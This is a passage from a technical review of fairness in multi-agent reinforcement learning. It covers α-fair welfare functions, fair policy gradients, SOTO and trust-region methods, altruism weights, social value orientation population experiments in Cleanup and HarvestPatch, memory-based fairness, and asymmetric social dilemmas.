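The literature calls this family of welfare functions α-fairness. The fairness exponent ρ determines how quickly an extra unit loses value as an agent gets richer. The function is the plain sum at ρ = 0 and proportional fairness at ρ = 1, and it approaches maximin as ρ grows. At ρ = 0.5, it is twice the sum of the square roots, so (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie because √9 + √1 and √4 + √4 both equal 4. A lower ρ favours (9, 1), and a higher ρ favours (4, 4). Wei and colleagues' altruistic utility belongs to this family when it weights both agents equally, with ρ = 1 − $q$, so their $q$ of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of 0.8.

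### Fair on average or fair every time

When returns depend on chance, the designer also has to decide when to apply the welfare function. Suppose a policy flips a coin at the start of each episode and gives the agents returns of either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the expected returns are (5, 5). The designer can calculate the welfare of the expected returns, or calculate the welfare of each outcome and then take the average. With Gini weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, the first method gives 5 and the second gives 10/3.

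| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 3.33 |
| Always (10, 0) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin flip ranks first under the welfare of expected returns, but under expected welfare it ranks below (4, 4) and no higher than always giving everything to the same agent.

That last tie is a good argument for using expected returns. If agents compete for something they cannot divide, a fair lottery seems clearly better than permanent favouritism, but expected welfare is the same for both. The lottery also evens out over many episodes, and after 100 coin flips each agent will have about 500. Expected returns are also more practical for proportional fairness, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so expected welfare is minus infinity whenever an agent has any chance of finishing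 an episode with nothing.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also favour the welfare of expected returns. They argue that expected welfare, which they attribute to Fan and colleagues (2022), cannot ensure fairness because welfare functions are non-linear. However, non-linearity explains why the two measures differ without showing which one is right.

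The case for expected welfare is that agents receive actual returns, not expected ones. In every episode of the coin flip, one agent gets nothing. Equal expected returns do not help that agent if the episode happens only once or the agent cannot wait for a later win. A designer who wants to prevent such outcomes should prefer (4, 4), and only expected welfare ranks it above the coin flip.

The choice also affects whether agents need a memory of past rewards. Suppose one of two agents, picked at random, receives 10 in the first round, and a controller decides who receives another 10 in the second. A controller with memory can give the second 10 to the other agent, so the returns are always (10, 10). A controller without memory can pick an agent at random with equal probability, but then half the time one agent ends up with 20 and the other with 0. Expected returns are (10, 10) in both cases,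 but expected welfare is 10 with memory and about 8.33 without.

Siddique and colleagues argue that the best action depends on the rewards so far, so their method takes accumulated rewards into account. This argument fits expected welfare better than their stated goal, the welfare of expected returns. A standard result on Markov decision processes is that a controller that sees the whole state can match the expected returns of any policy with memory by using only the current state and the time, though it may have to choose actions at random. Memory still helps agents that see only part of the state or cannot randomise.

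Randomising can raise the welfare of expected returns. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) reports that stochastic policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and the two options above illustrate this. If a group chooses (9, 1) with a probability of 4/15 and (4, 4) otherwise, its expected returns are about (5.33, 3.2). Their product is about 17.1, which is higher than the 16 from always choosing (4, 4). This mixture also meets the original definition of proportional fairness, under which the agents' percentage changes in return from moving to any alternative must not sum to more than zero. Moving to (9, 1) would raise the first return by 69 per cent and lower the second by 69 per cent, and moving to (4, 4) would lower the first by 25 per cent and raise the second by 25 per cent.

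### A policy gradient that favours poorer agents

A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy in the direction that increases an objective. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, derive this direction for proportional fairness. Their objective, for a starting state $s_0$, is

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log V_j(s_0),$$

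where $V_j(s_0)$ is agent $j$'s expected discounted return. The derivative of $\log V$ is $1/V$ times the derivative of $V$, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\nabla_{\theta_i} V_j(s_0)}{V_j(s_0)}.$$

The standard policy gradient theorem supplies the numerator:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} V_j(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_j(s_t, \vec a_t)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)\right].$$

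The advantage $A_j$ is how much more return agent $j$ can expect after the joint action $\vec a_t$ than it could expect before it. A positive advantage makes agent $i$ more likely to repeat its action, and a negative one makes it less likely. Substituting this into the previous equation gives the fair policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{A_j(s_t, \vec a_t)}{V_j(s_0)}\right) \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)\right].$$

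Each agent thus learns from the sum of all agents' advantages, each divided by that agent's expected return. Suppose one agent has an expected return of 100 and another has 10, and an action has an advantage of 5 for the first and −1 for the second. The advantages sum to 4, so an agent that maximises the sum of returns learns to repeat the action. Under the fair gradient, the action scores 5/100 − 1/10 = −0.05, so the agent learns to avoid it.

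Other welfare functions change only the weights. For the family indexed by ρ, the method divides each advantage by $V_j^\rho$. For the Gini function, it multiplies each advantage by the weight for that agent's rank. These weights do not depend on the size of the gap between two agents, and they change abruptly when one agent overtakes another.

Xu and colleagues average this objective over starting states, which places it between the two measures in the coin-flip example. The logarithm applies to expected returns from a given start, so luck during the episode can average out, but differences between starting positions cannot. In Cleanup, an agent that starts near the apples has an advantage over one that starts near the river, and the objective rewards the group for correcting this within the episode, even if random starting positions even out over time.

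Xu and colleagues apply the gradient by using the fair advantage in multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. They acknowledge that they have not proved that the resulting algorithm, fair MAPPO, improves the objective or converges.

### SOTO: learning self-interest before fairness

The fair gradient requires estimates of every agent's advantages, but in a decentralised system each agent can estimate only its own. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets agents exchange these estimates, but the combined signal is noisy. If welfare falls, an agent cannot easily tell whether it or another agent was responsible, and it may unlearn behaviour that was benefiting it.

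The paper's method, SOTO, therefore gives each agent a self-oriented and a team-oriented policy network. The self-oriented network trains only on the agent's own advantage. The team-oriented network trains on the welfare function and receives the usual observations, the estimated returns of the agent and its neighbours, and the action probabilities that the self-oriented network proposes. An agent can then copy the proposal when its estimated return is lower than its neighbours', and can learn to act differently when it is higher.

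Each agent chooses one of its networks at the start of an episode and again after each batch of experience. The probability of choosing the self-oriented network starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 by halfway through training. From then on, only the team-oriented network acts and learns.

FEN also lets an agent switch between selfish and unselfish behaviour, but its controller only selects a sub-policy, whereas SOTO's team-oriented network chooses every action to maximise the group's welfare. SOTO also works with any welfare function that has a gradient. The paper tests it with ρ = 0.9 and with Gini weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The Gini weights are strongly egalitarian, since in a group of ten the poorest agent counts 512 times as much as the richest.

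In the Matthew effect game, SOTO with the Gini function had a higher total return and a lower coefficient of variation than FEN. SOTO with ρ = 0.9 had higher total and minimum returns than FEN, but its agents' returns were less equal. This is consistent with the Gini weights putting much more emphasis on the poorest agents.

In a variant of the game, only two agents could collect one of the three resources. With SOTO (ρ = 0.9), these two learned to collect a lot of it, which made returns less equal but used a resource no other agent could reach. With FEN, the two agents collected no more than the others. The efficiency axiom favours SOTO's behaviour, whereas FEN's fair-efficient reward discourages an agent from moving above the average.

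In a traffic simulation, nine agents each controlled the lights at one junction, and an agent's reward was the negative of the waiting time there. SOTO with the Gini function had the lowest waiting times. Selfish agents did worse than a fixed cycle of lights. FEN had the longest total waiting time.

The third test was a data centre in which 16 hosts shared a network. A fixed rule that gave every host the same bandwidth produced the most equal results, but SOTO and most of the other learners moved more data. SOTO's results were also more equal than FEN's. These findings come from five training runs per method, in settings the paper's authors chose, but the comparison covers more realistic tasks than FEN's original experiments.

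Several ablations test whether the architecture matters as well as the objective. A single network trained directly on the welfare function did worse than SOTO in the Matthew effect game. Another, trained first on self-interest and then on welfare, kept up with SOTO early on but got worse as the welfare objective took over. Giving FEN's controller the Gini function as its reward produced a good total but less equality than the original FEN or SOTO.

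In job scheduling, however, a method with a central critic optimised the same Gini function and produced more equal results than SOTO. A central critic is a network that evaluates the whole group's situation. This method did badly in the Matthew effect game, which has more agents. SOTO's architecture is therefore mainly useful for optimising a welfare function without central information, and a small group whose designer has that information may not need it.

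The paper also proves that this kind of gradient method gets within some distance of the best achievable welfare. The proof assumes that expected returns are a concave function of the policy parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. If they are concave only locally, the guarantee covers only a local optimum. The distance also depends on the error from ignoring one agent's effect on others. According to the paper, this error may be substantial when agents depend on one another, as they do in Cleanup.

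### Trust regions and the ρ family

A gradient is reliable only for small changes, so a large step in the right direction can still make the outcome worse. Trust-region methods keep each new policy close to the old one. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to the objective

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_\rho\big(\nu + V_j(s_0)\big)\right],$$

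in which ν is a small positive constant that keeps the function away from zero. All agents share this objective. One round of training works as follows:

1. The method estimates every agent's advantages and divides them by $(\nu + V_j(s_0))^\rho$, as in the fair gradient.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent looks for a policy with the highest expected weighted advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy.
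4. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the changes that earlier agents have made.

An agent can always keep its old policy and score zero, so no agent has to accept a negative score. Xu and colleagues prove that the true objective rises by at least the sum of these scores, so it never falls from one round to the next, and it converges. They also prove that any joint policy the process settles on is a Nash equilibrium, which here means that no agent could raise the group's welfare by changing only its own policy.

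This guarantee is stronger than SOTO's because it does not require concave returns. But a Nash equilibrium may still be a poor outcome if several agents would have to change at once to improve it. For instance, in a version of Cleanup where apples need three cleaners to grow, one agent that starts to clean may achieve nothing.

The penalty in the proof is also too large to be practical. With seven agents, ρ = 1, ν = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum advantage of 1, its coefficient exceeds 28 million, so each update would be tiny. Xu and colleagues instead run two algorithms that replace the penalty with a limit on the size of each update. α-fair HATRPO caps the distance between the old and new policies, while α-fair HAPPO uses a simpler clipping rule. The proof does not strictly cover either algorithm, and it assumes that agents see the full state.

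Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms in Harvest and Cleanup with ρ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values of ρ generally led to more equal returns, as the theory predicts. The exception was α-fair HAPPO at 1.5, whose total in Cleanup dropped sharply at times during training. A high ρ almost eliminates the weight of successful agents, so the group's learning depends on its worst learner. If that agent explores badly, everyone's gradient becomes erratic. For α-fair HATRPO in Cleanup, the researchers limited updates ten times more strictly at ρ = 1.5 than at the lower values.

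The most informative comparison is with fair MAPPO, which has no theoretical guarantee. In Harvest, fair MAPPO matched α-fair HATRPO on total return and equality, and it achieved a higher total than α-fair HAPPO but with less equality. In Cleanup, it seemed to do better than both new algorithms. The proof makes the trust-region method easier to justify, but the experiments do not show that the method learns better policies.

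### Altruism towards others' logarithms

So far, every agent has had the same objective. In their paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues also study agents that give their own return extra weight. Agent $i$'s utility is

$$u_i = (1-\kappa)\log R_i + \kappa \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log R_j = \log R_i + \kappa \sum_{j \neq i} \log R_j.$$

The altruism weight κ applies to the whole group's welfare, including the agent's own return. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 counts everyone equally. (In Wei and colleagues' formula, equal weight corresponded to 0.5.)

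In the example game, a player whose partner cooperates gets $\log 4 + \kappa \log 4$ by cooperating and $\log 5 + \kappa \log 1$ by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

$$\kappa \geq \frac{\log(5/4)}{\log(4/1)} \approx 0.16.$$

With plain returns instead of logarithms, κ corresponds to $\tan\theta$ in linear social value orientation, so the threshold is 1/3, as before. Logarithms halve the required altruism because they measure proportional changes, and defecting raises the player's own return by a quarter but cuts the partner's by three-quarters.

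Xu and colleagues define a game's altruism level by this condition, which concerns only a partner who cooperates. If the partner defects, a cooperator gets $\log 1 + \kappa \log 5$ and a defector gets $\log 2 + \kappa \log 2$. Cooperating is then at least as good only if

$$\kappa \geq \frac{\log(2/1)}{\log(5/2)} \approx 0.76.$$

With plain returns, this threshold is 1/3 again. Logarithms thus make it easier to sustain cooperation but harder to escape mutual defection. Falling from 2 to 1 halves the cooperator's return, and a logarithm treats this as a serious loss. At κ = 0.5, the row player's utilities are:

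| Outcome for the row player | Plain returns | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 2.08 |
| Defects alone | 5.5 | 1.61 |
| Cooperates alone | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 3 | 1.04 |

Cooperating is always better with plain returns, but with logarithms each player does best by matching the partner. For any κ between about 0.16 and 0.76, the game is therefore a Stag Hunt, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Exceeding the low threshold of 0.16 gives players who already cooperate a reason to continue, but it does not mean that independent learners will start cooperating.

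In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents with different values of κ, in short episodes of 100 steps. With fair MAPPO, agents collected the most apples at κ = 0.7 and fewer at 0.2, where they coordinated less on cleaning. At κ = 1, they collected the fewest apples and had the least equal returns. Fully altruistic agents learn from everyone's successes, most of which have little to do with their own actions, so they have more trouble learning which of their own actions helped. Returns were still fairly equal at every κ, with equality scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. A second algorithm, closer to the theory but much less stable, did best at κ = 0.5. Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to compete seriously over them, so the results may not hold under scarcity.

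The same paper also found that proportional fairness outperformed the plain sum on total apples in this game.

### Positive returns and shared information

Logarithms require positive returns, and so does the wider ρ family when ρ is above zero, except in special cases. This excludes many tasks in their usual form. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* could not apply the family to traffic lights or data centres without changing the rewards, because the rewards in both tasks are negative costs. Fines cause the same problem in Cleanup and Harvest. The Gini function accepts negative returns.

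Adding a constant to every return removes the negative numbers, but it also changes what counts as fair. The larger the constant, the more the sum of logarithms behaves like a plain sum of returns. If both agents in the earlier example receive an extra 4, the options become (13, 5) and (8, 8). Their products are 65 and 64, so the unequal option now ranks higher under proportional fairness. Adding 10 to every payoff in the example game also moves the κ threshold at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium from 0.16 to 0.29, and the one at which mutual defection stops being an equilibrium from 0.76 to 0.39.

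The Gini function has the opposite weakness. Adding a constant to all returns does not affect its rankings, but changing one agent's units does. If a change of units doubles an agent's rewards, the Gini function may count that agent as better off and give the others more weight. Under proportional fairness, the same change adds log 2 to the welfare of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged, so proportional fairness is useful when agents' returns are not directly comparable.

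All these methods also need information about other agents during training. Fair MAPPO and the trust-region algorithms combine all agents' advantages and expected returns in each update. In SOTO's standard version, agents share their advantages with all other agents during training, but afterwards they share only their estimated returns, and only with neighbours. The fully decentralised version restricts both exchanges to neighbours and treats all other agents' advantages as zero, so an agent ignores any harm it does to agents outside its neighbourhood. In the traffic simulation, this version still had lower total and maximum waiting times than FEN.

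## Do fair-minded agents produce an equal group?

In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations of agents that had a social value orientation (SVO) and measured how the agents divided the reward.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing a new random group of five for each episode. The agents played Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

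Each agent had a target angle and paid a penalty when its share of the reward did not match that target. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target of 0° (selfish), 45° (equal concern) or 90° (altruistic), with four populations for each target per game. In mixed populations, the targets followed a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°, with 16 populations for each mean. The table gives average results at the end of training, with standard deviations in parentheses.

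| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality score | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 (0.09) | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 (0.09) |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 (0.01) | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 (0.03) | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 (0.08) |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 (0.13) | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 (0.09) |
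| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 (0.06) | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 (0.09) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 (0.03) | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 (0.10) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 (0.02) | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 (0.21) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 (0.04) | 1,938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 (0.08) |

In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists earned 2.6 times as much as selfish agents, but their equality score was only 0.29. A population would get about the same score if 29 per cent of its agents split all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. The uniform 45° agents had almost perfect equality but earned only 13 per cent more than selfish agents, whose equality score was already 0.90.

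Selfish agents can be equal in this kind of game because they all lose reward when the apples run out. Wei and colleagues saw the same in Harvest with two agents. Their selfish pairs had an equality score of 0.99 but collected about a third less than pairs trained on the utility that combines altruism with fairness.

In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° had the highest earnings and the highest equality score. They earned 3.4 times as much as the uniform altruists and scored 0.87 on equality.

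Because a high total can hide such concentration, McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (Welch's t = 4.21, p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2 (t = 2.43, p = 0.020).

These averages allow a rough estimate of the altruists' median return in HarvestPatch. The medians fit the table if collective return is the total for all 30 agents, which gives the altruists a mean of about 52 each. The selfish and 45° populations had means of about 20 and 22, and their medians were probably similar because returns within each population were so equal. For the medians of the three kinds of uniform population to average 15.8, the altruists' median must then have been about 6.

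### Why altruists split into givers and takers

McKee and colleagues explain that a population of altruists has a symmetry problem. If every agent wants the others to have the reward, some agents must go against their own preference and take it. Most agents therefore did the work that produced apples, and a few specialised in eating them.

The penalty formula makes this arrangement attractive. An agent with a target of 90° avoids the penalty only if it receives no reward while others receive some. If five such agents share equally, each has a reward angle of 45° and is 45° from its target. If one takes everything, it is 90° from its target, but the other four are on theirs, so the average gap falls to 18°.

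The formula also gives the taker no reason to stop. As long as the others earn nothing, the taker's reward angle is 0° whether it eats one apple or a hundred. Eating less would not reduce its penalty, and each apple adds 1 to its shaped reward.

The same calculation for other targets gives a different result:

| Target of all five agents | Average gap if they share equally | Average gap if one takes everything |
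|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0° | 45° |
| 75° | 30° | 27° |
| 90° | 45° | 18° |

Sharing has the smaller average gap for targets up to about 73°. The calculation ignores differences in how many apples each arrangement produces, and each agent learns to reduce its own penalty, not the average. Still, the calculation fits the HarvestPatch results, where equality was above 0.9 at moderate angles, 0.76 in the mixed 75° populations and 0.29 among uniform altruists.

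Specialised agents are also less adaptable. McKee and colleagues note that they keep to their roles even when the group changes. For example, if nine of the 30 agents were takers, about one in seven random groups of five would have no taker.

Kelley and Thibaut had already noticed a related problem in two-player games. If one player acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by pursuing its own payoff than by being equally generous. When two altruists each leave the last apple for the other, nobody eats it. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in their Harvest games, where agents with a target of 90° sometimes left apples for others to pick. In the open version, these agents left about 38 apples on the map and had a return of 255, compared with about 24 apples and a return of 420 for agents trained on a common reward.

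The linear form of SVO can also lead to specialisation, since two agents at 45° are rewarded equally whichever of them gets the apples. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues' pairs trained on the average reward had an equality score of 0.06, compared with 0.34 for selfish pairs. In both cases, only one agent cleaned in each of the ten runs. The selfish pairs were probably more equal because a selfish cleaner has to eat apples itself to earn any reward, while a cleaner that receives the average can leave all the eating to its partner.

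Wei and colleagues also measured how equally the agents divided the cleaning, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Inequity-averse pairs scored 0.60 for equality of reward but 0.22 for equality of work, mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner instead of helping to clean. Pairs with the combined utility scored 0.77 for reward and 0.74 for work.

To separate the effects of altruism and a preference for equality, Wei and colleagues kept the altruism weight at 0.7 and made the utility more averse to unequal returns. The agents then shared both rewards and cleaning more equally, but the total amount of cleaning hardly changed. In this game, stronger altruism increased the amount of cleaning up to a point, but the agents needed a separate preference for equality to share the work.

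### Problems with the population experiments

McKee and colleagues chose the penalty weight by testing several values on populations of 20 altruists and keeping the one with the highest collective return. They then used that weight for every other population. The 45° agents might have earned more with a weight chosen for them, and the altruists might have been more equal if the weight had been chosen partly for equality. Guo and colleagues did the same in 2025, choosing the weight at 90° before testing smaller angles. The choice of weight cannot explain why the mixed 75° populations beat the altruists in Cleanup, though, because it favoured the altruists.

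A bigger problem is that the study had no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed 75° populations may have succeeded because of their average angle instead of their diversity. Uniform and mixed populations can be compared directly only at a mean of 45°. There, the average HarvestPatch return was 665.9 for uniform populations and 764.1 for mixed ones, a difference well within the variation between populations, and Cleanup returns were close to zero for both.

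McKee and colleagues also tested whether a wider spread of angles helped. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread seemed to raise the median slightly when the mean angle was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). They found no significant interaction in Cleanup (p = 0.30), where the advantage of the mixed 75° populations was largest. The experiments support the claim that uniform altruism can produce great inequality, but are weaker evidence that diversity remedies it.

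Most of the equality scores for Cleanup are also uninformative. The uniform 45° populations scored 0.54, but their collective return was only 1.1, so they had almost nothing to divide, and the selfish populations' collective return was negative. Only the uniform altruists and the mixed populations at 60° and 75° earned enough for a useful comparison. Even at 60°, the standard deviation of the return was larger than its mean, probably because some populations learned to keep the river clean and others did not.

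Later studies do not settle the question. Guo and colleagues tested five angles in nine games and found the highest collective returns at 90°, but the altruists in HarvestPatch also had high collective returns and were still unequal. Madhushani and colleagues judged mixed groups by how varied their behaviour was and by how well a learner trained with them played with unfamiliar agents. Xu and colleagues' fully altruistic agents still had an equality score of about 0.8 in Cleanup, but they had plenty of apples and little to compete over.

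### Equality over a step, an episode or several episodes

An equality score also depends on the period over which it adds up rewards. Suppose two agents have one apple per step to divide. They could alternate every step, alternate every episode, or let the same agent eat every time. The table gives the equality score for each arrangement over different periods, using a decay of γλ = 0.9 for the smoothed rewards. These scores are one minus the ordinary Gini coefficient, so two agents score 0.5 when one takes everything. Wei and colleagues' version gives 0 in that case, so their pairs could score as low as 0.06.

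| Arrangement | One step | Smoothed rewards | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate every step | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate every episode | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same agent always eats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Over a single step, all three arrangements look equally unfair. Over one episode, a group whose members swap roles between episodes scores as low as one in which the same agent always cleans. Researchers usually measure equality over an episode. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for instance, uses episode returns to evaluate policies that language models write for Cleanup and Gathering. In Hughes and colleagues' guilty groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, and how fair this was depends partly on whether the same two cleaned every time.

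The period also affects what agents learn when they train on smoothed rewards. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes the same kind of decaying sum by its half-life, the number of steps after which a past reward counts half as much. The half-life is 6.6 steps at a decay factor of 0.9 and 69 steps at 0.99.

Suppose two agents in Cleanup swap roles every 100 steps, and the one in the field eats one apple per step. Just before each swap, the gap between their smoothed rewards is almost 100 per cent of their sum with a decay factor of 0.9, 46 per cent with 0.99, and 5 per cent with 0.999. With a low decay factor, an inequity penalty therefore discourages long turns even if the agents' total rewards are equal by the end of the episode.

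Longer periods are not always better, because it can matter when people receive their share. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between countries A and B. Under one plan, A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B receives the same in the next two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan B has none for the first two months.

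Alamdari and colleagues call fairness "long-term" if it is judged at the end, "periodic" if it is judged at regular intervals, "anytime" if it is judged at every step, and "bounded" if it is judged at chosen events, such as after every million doses. If the score is the smaller of the two running totals, both plans score 40,000 at the end. But averaged over the four month-ends, the plan that serves A first scores 15,000 and the even plan scores 25,000.

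Periodic scores can be too strict, since two people who take turns may be ahead at different times. Alamdari and colleagues therefore suggest instead adding up how far each person is above or below the average at every step, so that being ahead can make up for having been behind. The plan that serves A first would still be unfair by this measure, because B catches up at the end but is never ahead.

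Kumar and Yeoh describe a case where a long memory of past rewards may be unfair. Alice is alone for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob arrives. An allocator that counts all past rewards and tries to raise the lower total will favour Bob until he catches up, although nobody was deprived while Alice was alone. A decaying memory reduces this compensation, but it would also gradually discount the inequality caused by a real monopoly, so the designer has to decide which past inequalities still matter.

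### Why a fair policy may need a memory

Even when the aim is clear, an agent whose policy uses only the current state may be unable to take turns. In Alamdari and colleagues' doughnut-shop example, a server with one doughnut and two customers has to know who got the previous one to choose fairly. This kind of fairness is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history as well as the current state.

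The shares can also become unequal when every decision looks fair. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, an allocator gives one cake and one doughnut at each step, one item to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and Bob values it at 0.3, and both value the doughnut at 0.5. The allocator always gives Alice the doughnut because this makes the worse-off person's value at that step as high as possible. After 100 steps, Alice has a total value of 50 and Bob has 30. If the allocator kept track of the totals, it could give Alice the doughnut on 60 of the 100 steps, and both would end up with 38.

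Alamdari and colleagues solve this by adding a memory to the state. If the memory contains everything needed to calculate how well each person has done, standard reinforcement learning can train on a fairness score at each step. They prove that a finite memory is enough only if the measure of how people are doing has a finite number of possible values and a finite-state machine can calculate it from the history. If two customers strictly alternate, one bit is enough to record whose turn it is. Running totals can grow without limit if the process never ends, so they do not fit in a finite memory. This matters less for short episodes.

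A memory also makes learning harder, since the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of past shares. Alamdari and colleagues' method, FairQCM, reduces this problem. After each real step, it calculates what would have happened if the memory had held different totals, and learns from those cases too. It can do this because a doughnut adds one to a customer's total whatever the total was before.

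In a simulated shop with five customers, each at the counter only some of the time, FairQCM achieved higher welfare than a learner that stored the same totals without generating synthetic experiences. It also did better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember.

Kumar and Yeoh tested how much memory an allocator should have. At each step, it gave two resources to two of ten agents, and two of the ten nearly always valued the resources highly. An allocator that used only current needs favoured these two and produced high inequality. One with a full memory of the agents' totals did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no better than the allocator with no memory. Allocators with decaying memories kept inequality low even in the longest episodes. A decay of 0.99 worked well for maximising either the product of the agents' totals or the lowest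 total.

Kumar and Yeoh blame the failure on totals that keep growing, which give the network larger and larger inputs. But an allocator can account for the whole past without storing such large numbers. In one comparison method, Alamdari and colleagues stored only each person's lead over the worst-off person. These leads stay small if the allocation is nearly equal, and they are enough to identify who should be next when the aim is to raise the lowest total. But they are not enough to calculate the product of the totals, which also depends on how large the totals are.

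Both experiments used a central decision-maker that could keep track of everyone's share. Agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch act separately and see only part of the map. McKee and colleagues' agents had a recurrent network that could retain earlier observations, but those observations didn't include apples eaten out of the agent's sight. The agents also played with a new random group in each episode, so they could rarely repay the same partners later.

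## Is equal reward fair when agents differ?

Most methods so far treat equal returns as the ideal. Fehr and Schmidt made this assumption only for laboratory experiments, and regarded the right reference point in other settings as an empirical question. Agents in a Markov game may differ in rewards, abilities or roles. Demir and colleagues argue that designers should judge such agents relative to what each can earn. Their example is a tax that takes the same amount from everyone, which is equal but falls hardest on people with low incomes.

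Suppose two agents divide 20 apples, and the first earns a reward of 0.5 per apple while the second earns 1.5. If each picks 10, their returns are 5 and 15, for an equality score of 0.75. To equalize their returns, the first agent would have to pick 15 apples and the second 5. Each would then earn 7.5, and their combined return would fall from 20 to 15. Someone who compares raw rewards will object to the equal split of apples, while someone who adjusts for the difference in reward per apple will object to the unequal one.

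### A dilemma with unequal players

Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric when two agents differ in at least one of the payoffs R, T, S and P, but each agent's payoffs still meet the conditions for a dilemma. In a Markov game, the payoffs are expected returns under cooperative and defecting policies. An agent may have the advantage in one outcome but not in another.

In their main example, two prisoners face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each prisoner's reward is the negative of their years in prison. The last column shows each prisoner's rewards rescaled so that 0 is that prisoner's worst outcome and 1 is their best.

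| Outcome | First offender, repeat offender | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the repeat offender defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Only the first offender defects | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If only the repeat offender defects, the repeat offender serves five years and the other player serves three. A method that uses higher reward as a sign of defection would therefore misclassify the repeat offender as the more cooperative player.

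Inequity aversion makes this worse. The repeat offender is behind in every outcome, and defecting shortens their sentence by one year and narrows the gap by three, so envy adds to the temptation to defect. The first offender can narrow the gap by three years by cooperating, but this adds a year to their own sentence. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, in the only equilibrium, the first offender cooperates and the repeat offender defects. They serve eight years in total, one more than if both had cooperated, but their sentences are more equal.

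### Unequal pay and unequal powers in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues built four asymmetric games, two with unequal rewards and two with unequal abilities. Coins has two agents and Harvest has ten, five of each type.

With unequal pay, low-paid agents earn 0.5 per item and high-paid agents earn 1.5. The penalty for losing a coin also depends on the victim's pay, so a high-paid victim loses 3 and a low-paid victim loses 1. If the low-paid agent takes its partner's coin, the pair loses 2.5 overall. If the high-paid agent does so, the pair gains 0.5, which is what the partner would have earned from the coin, so the theft changes who gets the reward but not the total.

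In the version of Harvest with unequal powers, five agents have a wider beam. The beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. In Coins, one agent is "spawn-biased", meaning that after it takes its partner's coin, only coins in its own colour appear for 25 steps. This is a handicap among selfish agents because the partner takes most of those coins.

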